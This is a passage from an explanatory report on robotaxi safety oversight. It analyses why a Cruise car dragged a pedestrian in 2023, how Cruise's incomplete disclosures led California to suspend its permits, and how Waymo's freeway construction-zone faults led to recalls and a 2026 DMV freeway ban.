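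Commissioner John Reynolds said in the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023) that he believed robotaxis could make roads safer, but that there was not yet enough data to compare them with human drivers. Reynolds had been a senior lawyer at Cruise, according to The Frisc.

### The fire engine and the smaller fleet

On August 16, San Francisco asked the CPUC to suspend its decision. The San Francisco City Attorney (2023) objected that the companies could now expand without limits on area, hours or fleet size. NBC Bay Area reported that Cruise called the request unfortunate and said its technology had an "excellent safety record", while Waymo said it supported the CPUC's decision.

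The next day, a Cruise car carrying a passenger entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire engine crossing with its lights and siren on. The passenger went to hospital. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet immediately, and Cruise agreed (Hetzner, 2023, *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's streets*). The new limits were 50 cars by day and 150 at night, according to The Frisc.

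The cut reduced the number of people at risk but did not change how the cars drove. Cruise kept expanding within the limit and planned to launch in Los Angeles and other cities, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024).

### The crash, second by second

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the October crash. Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of Exponent's report and an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into how the company had dealt with regulators. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Exponent is known for working for defendants. The report's times and speeds come from the car's recordings and are probably reliable, but its judgements about blame need more scrutiny. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline.

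At 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car, a modified Chevrolet Bolt with nobody inside, was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street. A Nissan with a human driver was in the lane to its left. The light turned green and both cars set off. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal, and walked across the Cruise car's lane towards the Nissan's.

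| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
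| −0.25 | The Cruise software orders the car to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| +1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | A wheel fault triggers a stop | Slowing |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest after about 20 feet | 0 |

The Nissan driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

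### Why the car hit her

Exponent found no broken part or software malfunction that could have contributed to the crash. Like Uber's car in Tempe, the car behaved as its engineers had designed it to.

The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the woman crossed its lane. The Nissan's driver sped up too. The Cruise car's software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, but California law requires drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and Koopman thinks the car may have broken that law. NHTSA had also identified two public reports of other Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks, so this may not have been an isolated case.

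The extra speed mattered. Suppose the car had stayed at 13.5 mph after the woman left its lane. By a rough calculation from the published speeds, it would have been about 20 feet further back when she landed, with twice as much road in front of it. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it would also have needed only about half the distance to stop:

(13.5 / 18.4)² = 0.54

The software also failed to anticipate the collision in the next lane. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, its predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision. But it used those predictions only to check whether either would get in the Cruise car's way. It could not predict that they might hit each other and that the impact might knock one of them off its predicted path. The Cruise car held its speed for about a second after the Nissan hit her, then accelerated gently.

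By then Cruise's software was losing track of the woman. She had gone over the Nissan's bonnet and onto its roof, and a tumbling body doesn't look or move much like a person walking. The software recognised her only intermittently, and last did so 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. It didn't take into account that a person had been a few feet away a moment earlier. Uber's software had a similar weakness.

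The car finally braked because its software treated an unidentified object in its lane as a possible pedestrian. That was a sensible precaution, but it came about half a second after she landed, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed at that moment, so the car would have had to react instantly. That is a harsh standard even for a computer, and Koopman accepts that some delay may be unavoidable, though even a slightly faster response would probably have hurt her less. The software had a better opportunity earlier, in the more than two seconds between the Nissan hitting her and the last chance to brake.

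### Why it drove on

After a collision, Cruise's software decided whether to stay put or pull over based on what the car had hit, how severe the collision seemed and where on the car it had happened. Having both options made sense because a car blocking a lane after a scrape with another car is a nuisance and sometimes a danger.

The software classified the woman well enough, since it treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, but it got her location wrong. It used an object's last detected position to determine which side of the car had been hit. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar barely detected her, and only one raised leg was in view, bent towards the next lane. The software concluded that she was beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car therefore pulled over, instead of making an emergency stop and staying there as it would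 have after a frontal impact.

The car could have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software rejected the spot and the car set off to find another. It could have travelled up to 100 feet in the search.

The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, too soon for any remote worker to prevent it. It had contacted remote assistance but moved without waiting for an answer. Staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car had already been dragging the woman for up to three seconds.

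Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to move off so quickly because the company had been criticized for blocking traffic. The public version of Exponent's report doesn't confirm this, but Cruise did have an incentive to do so. Every car that stopped in a lane could add to the city's count, while the danger of moving off too soon wasn't apparent until a person was under the car.

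The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the car's left-hand camera the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. Koopman infers that Cruise hadn't trained the software on pictures of legs sticking out from under a car.

### Why it stopped after 20 feet

The car stopped because its software registered a fault, not because it had detected a person. The woman's body was resisting the car's movement, and the left front wheel began to spin. The left rear wheel had also turned by a different amount from the others, and the difference grew large enough to trigger the fault. Luu explains in notes on the Quinn Emanuel report that the system mistook this difference for a failed wheel-speed sensor.

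Cruise's cars were programmed to stop when they lost enough of their ability to drive. This safeguard, meant for faulty sensors, took effect only because the woman's body happened to disturb the car's wheels. The car took another three seconds to stop, with a tyre on her leg. Without the safeguard, the car could have dragged her five times as far.

### Was it an unforeseeable accident?

Cruise argued that a human driver had caused a bizarre accident that nobody could reasonably have planned for. The police found the Nissan's driver most at fault, and the woman had crossed against the signal. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", and according to the Quinn Emanuel report, staff used the words "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car should have kept track of her.

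Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, which is a fairly good defence of the impact itself. The Nissan hit her only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and Exponent estimated that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop.

But adding those times together makes the collision look harder to avoid than it was, because a car takes longer to reach the same spot when it is braking. A driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision in 2 seconds would have started braking 0.9 seconds before the impact, and Exponent calculated that 0.78 seconds was enough. So the quickest of the drivers Exponent considered reasonable could have stopped in time, though probably most could not. A computer that is supposed to react faster than people should have had a better chance, but only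 if its engineers had designed it to respond to a collision in the next lane.

The defence doesn't apply to the dragging, because the Nissan's driver had nothing to do with the Cruise car's decision to pull over. Exponent itself says that an alert human driver would have known they had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

Cruise's engineers had to decide what the car should do after hitting something that might be a person when it couldn't tell where that person was. They didn't have to foresee the whole chain of events, with the Nissan, the thrown pedestrian and the raised leg, because people end up under cars in ordinary crashes too. A former employee told Mathews that the robotaxis couldn't see objects too close to the ground, and that staff joked about one running over the mayor's cat. This account is anonymous and was given after the crash, but it fits what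 went wrong.

The design was therefore inadequate for the aftermath of a crash, whoever caused it. The case against Cruise over the first impact is weaker and rests mainly on the car's speed and its failure to react when the Nissan hit the pedestrian.

### The recall

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed on November 7, recalled the collision-detection software in 950 cars. All 950 had a defect that could make a car pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. The affected software dated as far back as October 2021, so the defect may have been present for almost the entire time Cruise ran its driverless service.

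Cruise had spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to learn when the fault could recur. It then changed the software so that the car would stay still in the same situation. It installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before those cars returned to the road. Cruise owned all the cars, so there were no customers to notify. It had already recalled its software after a driverless car hit a city bus in March, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*.

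The November recall addressed the most dangerous fault, which was how the car behaved after a collision. It did not cover other faults in how the car anticipated a crash in the next lane, kept track of someone who had just been hit, or slowed down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

### Which gate could have caught the fault?

Test mileage would almost certainly have missed it. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reported Cruise's estimate that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened as often as once every 10 million miles. At that rate, a 50,000-mile test would have had a 0.5% chance of producing one. Cruise said it had driven more than five million miles before injuring a pedestrian. Even with the fault present throughout, a fleet would have about a 61% chance of driving five million miles without such a collision:

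e^(−5/10) = 0.61

A collision of this kind once in 10 million miles is frequent enough to matter. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about two crashes with a serious injury or death in that distance, from all causes combined. If every collision of this kind had caused a serious injury, this one fault would have caused such crashes at nearly half the benchmark rate.

The CPUC wasn't looking for this kind of fault. Its staff reviewed a plan for protecting passengers, and the car that dragged the woman was carrying no passengers. The city's proposed benchmarks probably wouldn't have exposed the fault either, because they would have measured problems such as blocked lanes. A car might even have scored better on them by pulling over quickly. But the benchmarks would have slowed Cruise's growth, and with fewer cars on the road, the fault would have had fewer chances to hurt someone.

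If the DMV had required a safety case, an official reading it might have asked how the car would detect anyone underneath it before moving. But a short description could easily have stated that the car pulls over safely after minor collisions, without mentioning what its lidar couldn't detect.

Cruise's own review before launch had the best chance of catching the danger that a car would move after hitting a pedestrian. Engineers could have run a car into a dummy on a closed course, varying the angle and the position of the dummy's limbs, and checked that the car then stayed still. They could also have required a remote worker's approval before any movement after a collision with a possible pedestrian, as Koopman recommends. Nobody outside Cruise knows whether its engineers had identified this danger and accepted it or had never considered it, because the investigators didn't review the company's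 wider safety work.

Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early and should have taken its cars' repeated interference with fire crews as a warning. A safety driver would very probably have prevented the dragging, but keeping one in the car wouldn't necessarily have revealed the fault. If 150 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would take nearly two years to cover 10 million miles. Even then, engineers would have found the fault only by simulating what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over.

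On October 3, the day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, said no, because they thought the cars' overall record didn't justify it. Cruise later estimated that the same 150 cars would have had about a 3% chance of a similar collision over the next three weeks. That gives the decision some support, but Vogt and West didn't have the estimate at the time. They knew that a car had dragged a woman along the street, that the rest of the fleet ran the same kind of software, and that their own engineers were worried. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on California's roads until the DMV suspended the company's permits on October 24.

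## What Cruise told regulators and how it lost its permits

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees had heard that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise staff briefed federal and state regulators that morning and didn't mention the dragging.

Most of what outsiders know about these briefings comes from the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise commissioned the day after it lost its permits. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed about 205,000 documents. They didn't interview any regulators, so their account of the meetings comes from one side.

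### The first night

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona had the first chance to notice what had happened. According to notes from an internal Cruise review, one worker could "see and hear the bumps" and another saw the car pulling over. Cruise didn't interview the two workers until October 10. By the time the law firm Quinn Emanuel learned of them, Cruise had announced mass layoffs. One declined the firm's interview request and the other didn't respond.

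One of the contractors who went to the scene took more than 100 photos and videos, and saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. The files reached a company database at 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database during the day, but Cruise can't tell which of them looked at the pictures.

Staff at Cruise's headquarters were busy with the press. Early news reports left out the Nissan, and the fire department said only that rescuers had found a woman pinned under an autonomous vehicle. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video proving that the Nissan hit her first, but it ended before the Cruise car dragged her. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Shortly after midnight, communications staff drafted a statement for reporters that said the Cruise car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting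 her, not yet knowing that this was false.

A 45-second, nine-camera video showing the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't alert anyone until 6:28, when it had finished processing the rest of the car's data.

### What Cruise knew by breakfast

At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, wrote in a 77-person chat channel that the car had driven on for another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was underneath at the time. "I believe so," he replied. He had worked it out from data at the remote assistance centre.

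More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting that covered the dragging, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. During the first meeting, West told Vogt and other leaders that the car had moved after the collision. In messages that Luu transcribed, Vogt responded by suggesting that Cruise simulate what one of its cars would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought might be "quite powerful".

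Cruise's leaders decided not to correct their public statement that the car had stopped immediately. One person told the lawyers that they had feared losing credibility if they edited it. The claim had started as an honest mistake, but senior communications staff knew after the morning meetings that it was wrong. Cruise's staff kept repeating it to reporters well into the afternoon, and outlets including CNBC and ABC News published it. It stayed in the company's prepared comments until October 13.

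### The briefings of October 3

Cruise planned to play the full video for regulators and wait for questions. Staff knew the hardest question would be about the car's second movement. While they prepared for the federal briefing, the deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, called that movement the "biggest issue", and Wood had an explanation ready.

At 10:30 a.m., Wood played the video to NHTSA two or three times from his home computer, over a connection that kept freezing or blanking the picture. During one showing, he paused after the impact to take questions and didn't restart the video. A Cruise lawyer told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it received the complete file. Cruise uploaded the file at 1:40 p.m.

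An hour after the NHTSA briefing began, Wood showed a video to the DMV and the California Highway Patrol. Cruise left the dragging out of this briefing. The DMV was considering whether to let Cruise expand its San Francisco fleet, and the agency's director watched from Cruise's offices, where he had come for a meeting about the expansion that was arranged before the crash. Cruise's team hadn't discussed the dragging while preparing for this briefing, although Fenrick and Wood had discussed it about two hours earlier.

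After the DMV meeting, Fenrick wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian", according to Luu's transcription. She called this a concern, but others were apparently relieved. One interviewee recalled a participant saying they were "kind of lucky" the DMV hadn't asked.

Engineers presented a chart of the car's movements to the crisis team and then, soon after noon, to senior leaders. Vogt and West rejected the idea of grounding the fleet at the meeting with senior leaders. Nobody called NHTSA or the DMV afterwards to explain what their officials might have missed.

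The video finally played properly at 3:30 p.m., when Cruise showed it to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. The officials asked about the car's second movement and watched the recording as many as six times. Two of the four Cruise employees present had not seen it before, and one described the moment the car started moving again as a "jolt of lightning".

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) got only a phone call, in which Jose Alvarado, a Cruise government affairs manager, described the crash without mentioning the dragging. He said he offered to show the video and the CPUC's analyst declined, but she swore that he made no such offer. Some internal Cruise messages support him, including one from October 10, before the dispute began. A second CPUC employee declared that Cruise had never volunteered the video to her either, though she had dealt with the company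 only through a formal request for information. Cruise answered that request on October 19, the deadline, with the full video and a written summary that still didn't mention the dragging.

### The written reports

NHTSA's crash-reporting order required a description of what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise assigned the report to a paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging. Fenrick, who did know, and a communications director approved his draft. Colleagues changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the car's second movement. The paralegal filed the report at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after NHTSA had received the video.

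An update was due within ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, particularly about the pedestrian. One said no, meaning only that he had heard nothing about her medical condition. The paralegal thought he meant there was no news at all, and reported no updates. By then, Forbes had published a local politician's statement that the car had dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

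In its third report, in early November, Cruise finally said that the car had pulled "the individual forward". General Motors had urged Cruise to include this, but a Cruise lawyer had resisted, arguing that the forthcoming recall report would cover it.

The DMV received even less in writing. Cruise filed an insurance form that had no space to describe the crash. California had another form that did, but Cruise understood it to apply only to cars operating under a testing permit, and this car had a deployment permit. If Cruise was right, a minor collision involving a test car could have required a fuller report to the DMV than this crash, the worst in the company's history. The DMV therefore relied heavily on what Cruise chose to say in the meeting.

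### What did the DMV see?

The DMV maintains that the video it saw on October 3 ended when the car first stopped. It learned about the second movement from another government agency. Most of the Cruise participants who remembered which video Wood played said it was the full one, though one agreed with the DMV.

The physical evidence doesn't settle whether Wood played the full video at the meeting. The agenda linked to a 12-second clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. Wood had the full video on his computer, and he said it was the only file in his media player's history. But Cruise's security analysts couldn't establish which version he had played or whether it had played to the end. Right after the meeting, Wood apologised to a colleague for "bandwidth issues".

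DMV officials remembered seeing the car brake and stop, which fits a full video that froze part-way through, or perhaps the 14-second version, but not the 12-second clip. Some Cruise staff suggested that the officials had looked away in shock. That might explain why one or two missed the dragging, but eight officials attended remotely, and the city's officials noticed the movement as soon as they had a clear picture. The most likely explanation is that Wood played the right file and the DMV never properly saw the end of it.

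Cruise's later behaviour made its account harder to believe. On October 10, the DMV asked for a long recording from all nine cameras by the next day. Cruise waited until October 13 to show a nine-minute video from six cameras. The video lacked the low front views, which showed the impact and the second movement most clearly. Officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the original 45-second video that day. At a meeting on October 16, a DMV official accused Cruise of misleading the department, and a highway patrol official told the company it had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer such facts.

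Quinn Emanuel considered the argument over the video irrelevant because Cruise should have told the DMV about the dragging anyway. That seems right, since Wood or anyone else in the meeting could have explained it in one sentence, even over a bad connection.

### The two suspension orders

On October 24, the California DMV suspended two Cruise permits with immediate effect. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the deployment permit ended Cruise's commercial service in the state, and its *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the driverless testing permit stopped the company's other driverless cars. Each order gives one reason about the cars and another about the company's honesty.

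| Permit | Safety finding | Disclosure finding |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The cars' performance shows that they "are not safe for the public's operation" (section 228.20(b)(6)) | Cruise misrepresented information about the safety of its technology (section 228.20(b)(3)) |
| Driverless testing | Public safety requires an immediate suspension (section 227.42(c)) | Cruise's omission made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public (section 227.42(b)(5)) |

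Because the car tried to pull over with a person underneath, the DMV concluded that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a crash involves a pedestrian. Officials could have made this safety finding even if Cruise had told them everything on the first day, and the recall two weeks later supported it.

The DMV based its disclosure findings on the October 3 meeting. It argued that Cruise's omission itself endangered the public by delaying officials' assessment of the cars. The DMV accused Cruise of misrepresentation only in the deployment order. Quinn Emanuel's account of the legal grounds quotes only the testing order, so it leaves out this more serious accusation.

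It's hard to tell which finding mattered more. Koopman thinks Cruise had to shut down mainly because of its poor disclosure, and the timing partly supports him. The DMV had the full video for 11 days before it acted, and its officials complained during that time that Cruise had misled them. But they also needed time to work out why the car had moved, and the defect was serious enough to justify a suspension by itself.

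Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), but it never regained its suspended permits. To get them back, it had to explain the cause of the crash, show that it had tested its changes, and say why it hadn't shared complete information at first.

### Penalties and the end of Cruise

In a blog post published 21 minutes after the DMV sent the orders, Cruise said it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, including the full video. In December, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) called this misleading and ordered Cruise to show why it shouldn't be punished. The ruling said leaving out essential facts could break the commission's rules even if nobody intended to mislead.

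Cruise offered to pay $75,000. A judge at the California Public Utilities Commission asked why it shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full story, or $112,500 in total. Cruise later raised its offer to that amount.

| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | The DMV suspends both driverless permits, so the CPUC's permission for driverless rides lapses too |
| Late October 2023 | Cruise pauses driverless operation in every city |
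| November 2023 | Vogt resigns |
| December 14, 2023 | Cruise announces that it will cut 24% of its workforce; much of the senior leadership leaves |
| May 2024 | Cruise resumes automated driving in Phoenix, with safety drivers |
| June 20, 2024 | The CPUC imposes the $112,500 penalty |
| September 30, 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay $1.5 million under an NHTSA consent order over its incomplete crash reports |
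| November 2024 | Cruise admits a criminal charge and agrees to a $500,000 fine |
| December 10, 2024 | General Motors stops funding robotaxis |

By January 2024, 11 employees who had some part in the briefings had left Cruise. Carrier Management (2024) described the CPUC's penalty as the largest possible, though the December ruling had also cited a general utilities law that allows up to $100,000 per offence. The settlement required Cruise to send reports on its California collisions to the CPUC and NHTSA, according to Claims Journal's *GM's Self-Driving Cruise Unit To Pay $112K for Delaying Crash Report* (2024).

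The three penalties totaled $2,112,500. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, about 5,000 times as much, so the fines alone would have been a weak deterrent. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it couldn't run its main service and had to go back to safety drivers while Waymo kept growing.

When General Motors gave up on robotaxis, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It moved Cruise's technical work towards driver assistance for ordinary cars. General Motors might have done so even without the crash, but the suspension made both problems worse.

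### Incompetence or deceit?

Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, weak coordination and "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found the evidence didn't establish that Cruise intended to deceive regulators.

There is plenty of evidence that Cruise's response was disorderly. More than 200 people passed through the online "war room", and nobody took charge. Staff abandoned the company's response plan because they found it too laborious. The chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, said he attended the DMV briefing without knowing about the dragging. Vogt and West disbanded the crisis team within 24 hours of the crash. Hostility toward officials is also well documented. The head of government affairs wrote that one San Francisco transport official was "only capable of looking for fault on us".

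The lawyers also gave a good reason to doubt that Cruise had planned a cover-up. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and answered the city's questions about it. Hiding the dragging from the DMV would have made little sense while showing it to other agencies that could pass it on, as one of them did.

But a company can mislead a regulator without planning to. Some Cruise employees realised on October 3 that officials had probably missed the most important fact, and they did not correct the misunderstanding. Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent deals mainly with what staff meant to do before the meetings, and is less convincing about what they did afterwards.

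In November 2024, Cruise admitted a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors can take the charge to court if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. The terms include a safety compliance programme and annual reports.

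Prosecutors accepted much of Quinn Emanuel's account, including the technical trouble and the prompt upload of the video. The charge concerned the written report, which Cruise didn't correct even in its ten-day update. On that report, Cruise's admission deserves more weight than the finding of Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise was paying. No court tested the evidence, and a company may admit an offence to avoid a trial, but the charge included intent, and Cruise had good lawyers and every reason to resist an accusation it could easily disprove.

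Another reason to question the law firm's independence is that its clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, as Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal messages at length but none from General Motors, and says almost nothing about contacts between the two companies. It states that General Motors pressed Cruise to correct its third federal report, which reflects well on the parent company, but not what General Motors executives knew in the first days after the crash.

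Smith is most critical of how Cruise treated the press and the public. He argues that Cruise misled them and that at some point this became intentional. The evidence of intent is stronger here than for any scheme against regulators, because senior staff discussed the false impression and chose not to correct it. Cruise's head of communications wrote that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press", but it had already given reporters a false statement.

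Luu instead thinks that the behaviour Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones would have been. This is only his impression, but it fits a company that treated a pedestrian's injury partly as a publicity problem. A former industry executive told him that companies get good at handling incidents by dealing openly with many small ones, and get terrible at it if they can cover those up until a big one happens.

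If Luu is right, replacing a few executives wouldn't fix the problem, and other companies could repeat it. But Luu's argument doesn't excuse Cruise. A software company that plays down an outage mostly annoys its customers, while Cruise needed the state's permission to drive among people who had never agreed to use its product.

### Why this gate failed

The DMV had the legal power to stop Cruise on October 3, but Cruise had the car, the recordings and the engineers who could interpret them. Cruise waited for officials to ask questions, and an official who believed the car had stopped after the crash had no reason to ask how far it had dragged someone.

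An omission is also harder to catch than a lie. The first federal report described the Nissan, the Cruise car's braking and its impact with the woman, but left out the most important fact, that the car then dragged her. An official could have checked each statement in the report against the video, found nothing false, and still missed the omission.

Suppose one in ten crashes involves a serious fault that only the company can see. If the company always volunteers such faults, officials can rely on a report that mentions none. If it volunteers half of them, officials will learn of five faults in 100 crashes and receive 95 reports that mention none, five of which omit a fault. Such a report lowers the chance of a hidden fault only from 10% to about 5%. If the company never volunteers a fault, officials learn nothing from a report that mentions none.

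Officials can't tell from a company's reports alone which kind of company they are dealing with. In this case they had outside help, because firefighters had lifted the car off the woman, city officials had seen the full video, and a politician had talked to a reporter. Most of the evidence behind a launch has no such witnesses, and the company may be the only one that knows if a simulation goes badly or a car narrowly misses a cyclist at night.

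This can happen even at an honest company, because its staff decide which events are relevant and usually want the service to continue. Cruise's engineers wanted to discuss grounding the fleet, while its press and government affairs staff were trying to show that another driver was to blame. Regulators mostly met the press and government affairs staff, with one engineer to run the video.

Regulators can depend less on the company by requiring the complete recording of every serious crash and the remote staff's logs within hours, and having their own engineers review them. They could also interview the remote staff and the people who went to the scene. This would have required little new technology in 2023. The full video of the dragging was ready less than five hours after the crash, but the DMV did not receive it until ten days later.

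## Restricting a fleet without shutting it down

California shut down Cruise's entire driverless service in a day. When Waymo's cars showed faults in 2025 and 2026, the company and its regulators mostly chose narrower measures, such as a software update or a ban on driving on one type of road.

| Measure | Who decides | What happens to the service |
|---|---|---|
| Software fix | Waymo's Field Safety Committee, which reviews incidents on the road | Cars usually keep running while they get the update |
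| Recall | Waymo's Safety Board, or NHTSA if it orders one | Nothing changes unless Waymo also pauses some driving |
| Voluntary pause | The Field Safety Committee | Cars avoid certain roads, places or weather until Waymo lets them return |
| Permit restriction | The state, which in California means the DMV | Cars stay away until the state lifts the restriction |

### What a recall means for a robotaxi

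In a recall, a manufacturer formally tells NHTSA that its vehicles have a safety defect and that it will fix them. Owners of ordinary cars often have to take them to a dealer, but Waymo usually sends its cars new software.

Sometimes the recall comes long after the fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo filed that May, covered 1,212 cars with software older than a November 2024 release. Waymo has also announced recalls before it had a permanent fix. Readers therefore can't tell from a headline about thousands of recalled robotaxis whether the danger has passed.

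Waymo calls its recalls voluntary, and its own board makes the decision, but NHTSA may already be investigating by then. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation into Waymo's behaviour around school buses on October 17, 2025, in response to media reports. Waymo's board decided on a recall more than six weeks later.

### The first freeway pause

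Waymo had offered the public freeway rides for about five months when its cars began driving into construction zones. On April 11, 2026, one passed a ramp closure sign in Phoenix and entered a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee started meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until staff had improved how the cars learned about closures and responded to them. This account comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote.

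On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple whose Waymo sped through a construction zone that month while police chased it. The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19.

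The Safety Board reviewed the problem on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 cars. The freeway restriction had already been in force for almost three weeks, so this delay probably put nobody at risk. The recall report, filed on June 17, listed the 13 entries from April and May.

Waymo started installing new software on June 16. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed a car down if it might be inside one. Waymo also let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a closure. Its cars began returning to the freeways on June 25, and the whole fleet had the update by June 29. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo said it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily, so it presumably also decided when the cars were ready to return.

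### The November ban

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6, according to recall documents described by Rivers. That count presumably includes the three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5.

The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police drive slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. The Waymo went briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. A video of the encounter spread widely.

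Waymo updated its software on November 6 so that its cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones.

On November 11 the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Its spokesman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones posed an "imminent hazard" and had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The DMV acted six days after the Route 101 incident, whereas it took 22 days after the Cruise crash. It had seen the same problem before, and it could now impose a much narrower restriction than a full suspension.

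The order changed both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026), so the company can't send even empty driverless cars onto the state's freeways. It can still test there with safety drivers, and has continued to do so. Waymo is therefore back at the second of the seven steps for California freeways.

The ban became public on November 17. At about the same time, Waymo announced that it had also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars may therefore have kept using freeways in other states for several days after California found them too dangerous to use its freeways.

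### What Waymo has to prove

According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. It hasn't said publicly how reliable they have to be. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reported on November 18 that neither the DMV nor Waymo had given a date for freeway rides to resume.

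Waymo filed another freeway recall on November 19, covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. The interim remedy keeps them off freeways. As of November 30, the company was still working on a permanent fix.

Since closed lanes are rare, it makes more sense to test that fix by counting closures than by counting miles. Suppose the layout of one closure in 200 confuses the software. A company that tested its cars at 300 different closures would still have a 22% chance of seeing no failures:

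(1 − 1/200)^300 = 0.22

Showing that the rate was below one in 200 would take about 600 different closures without a failure, by the rule of three. Even then, a fleet that passed 1,000 closures a month could meet up to five confusing ones.

The closures have to be different because Waymo's cars run much the same software. If one car misreads a row of cones, the next will probably misread it too, so sending 50 cars past one closure is closer to one test than to 50. The 13 entries in the spring happened on three dates, seven of them on a single day. A misread closure can also send several cars towards the same road crew, unless staff divert the rest of the fleet after the first mistake.

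### School buses

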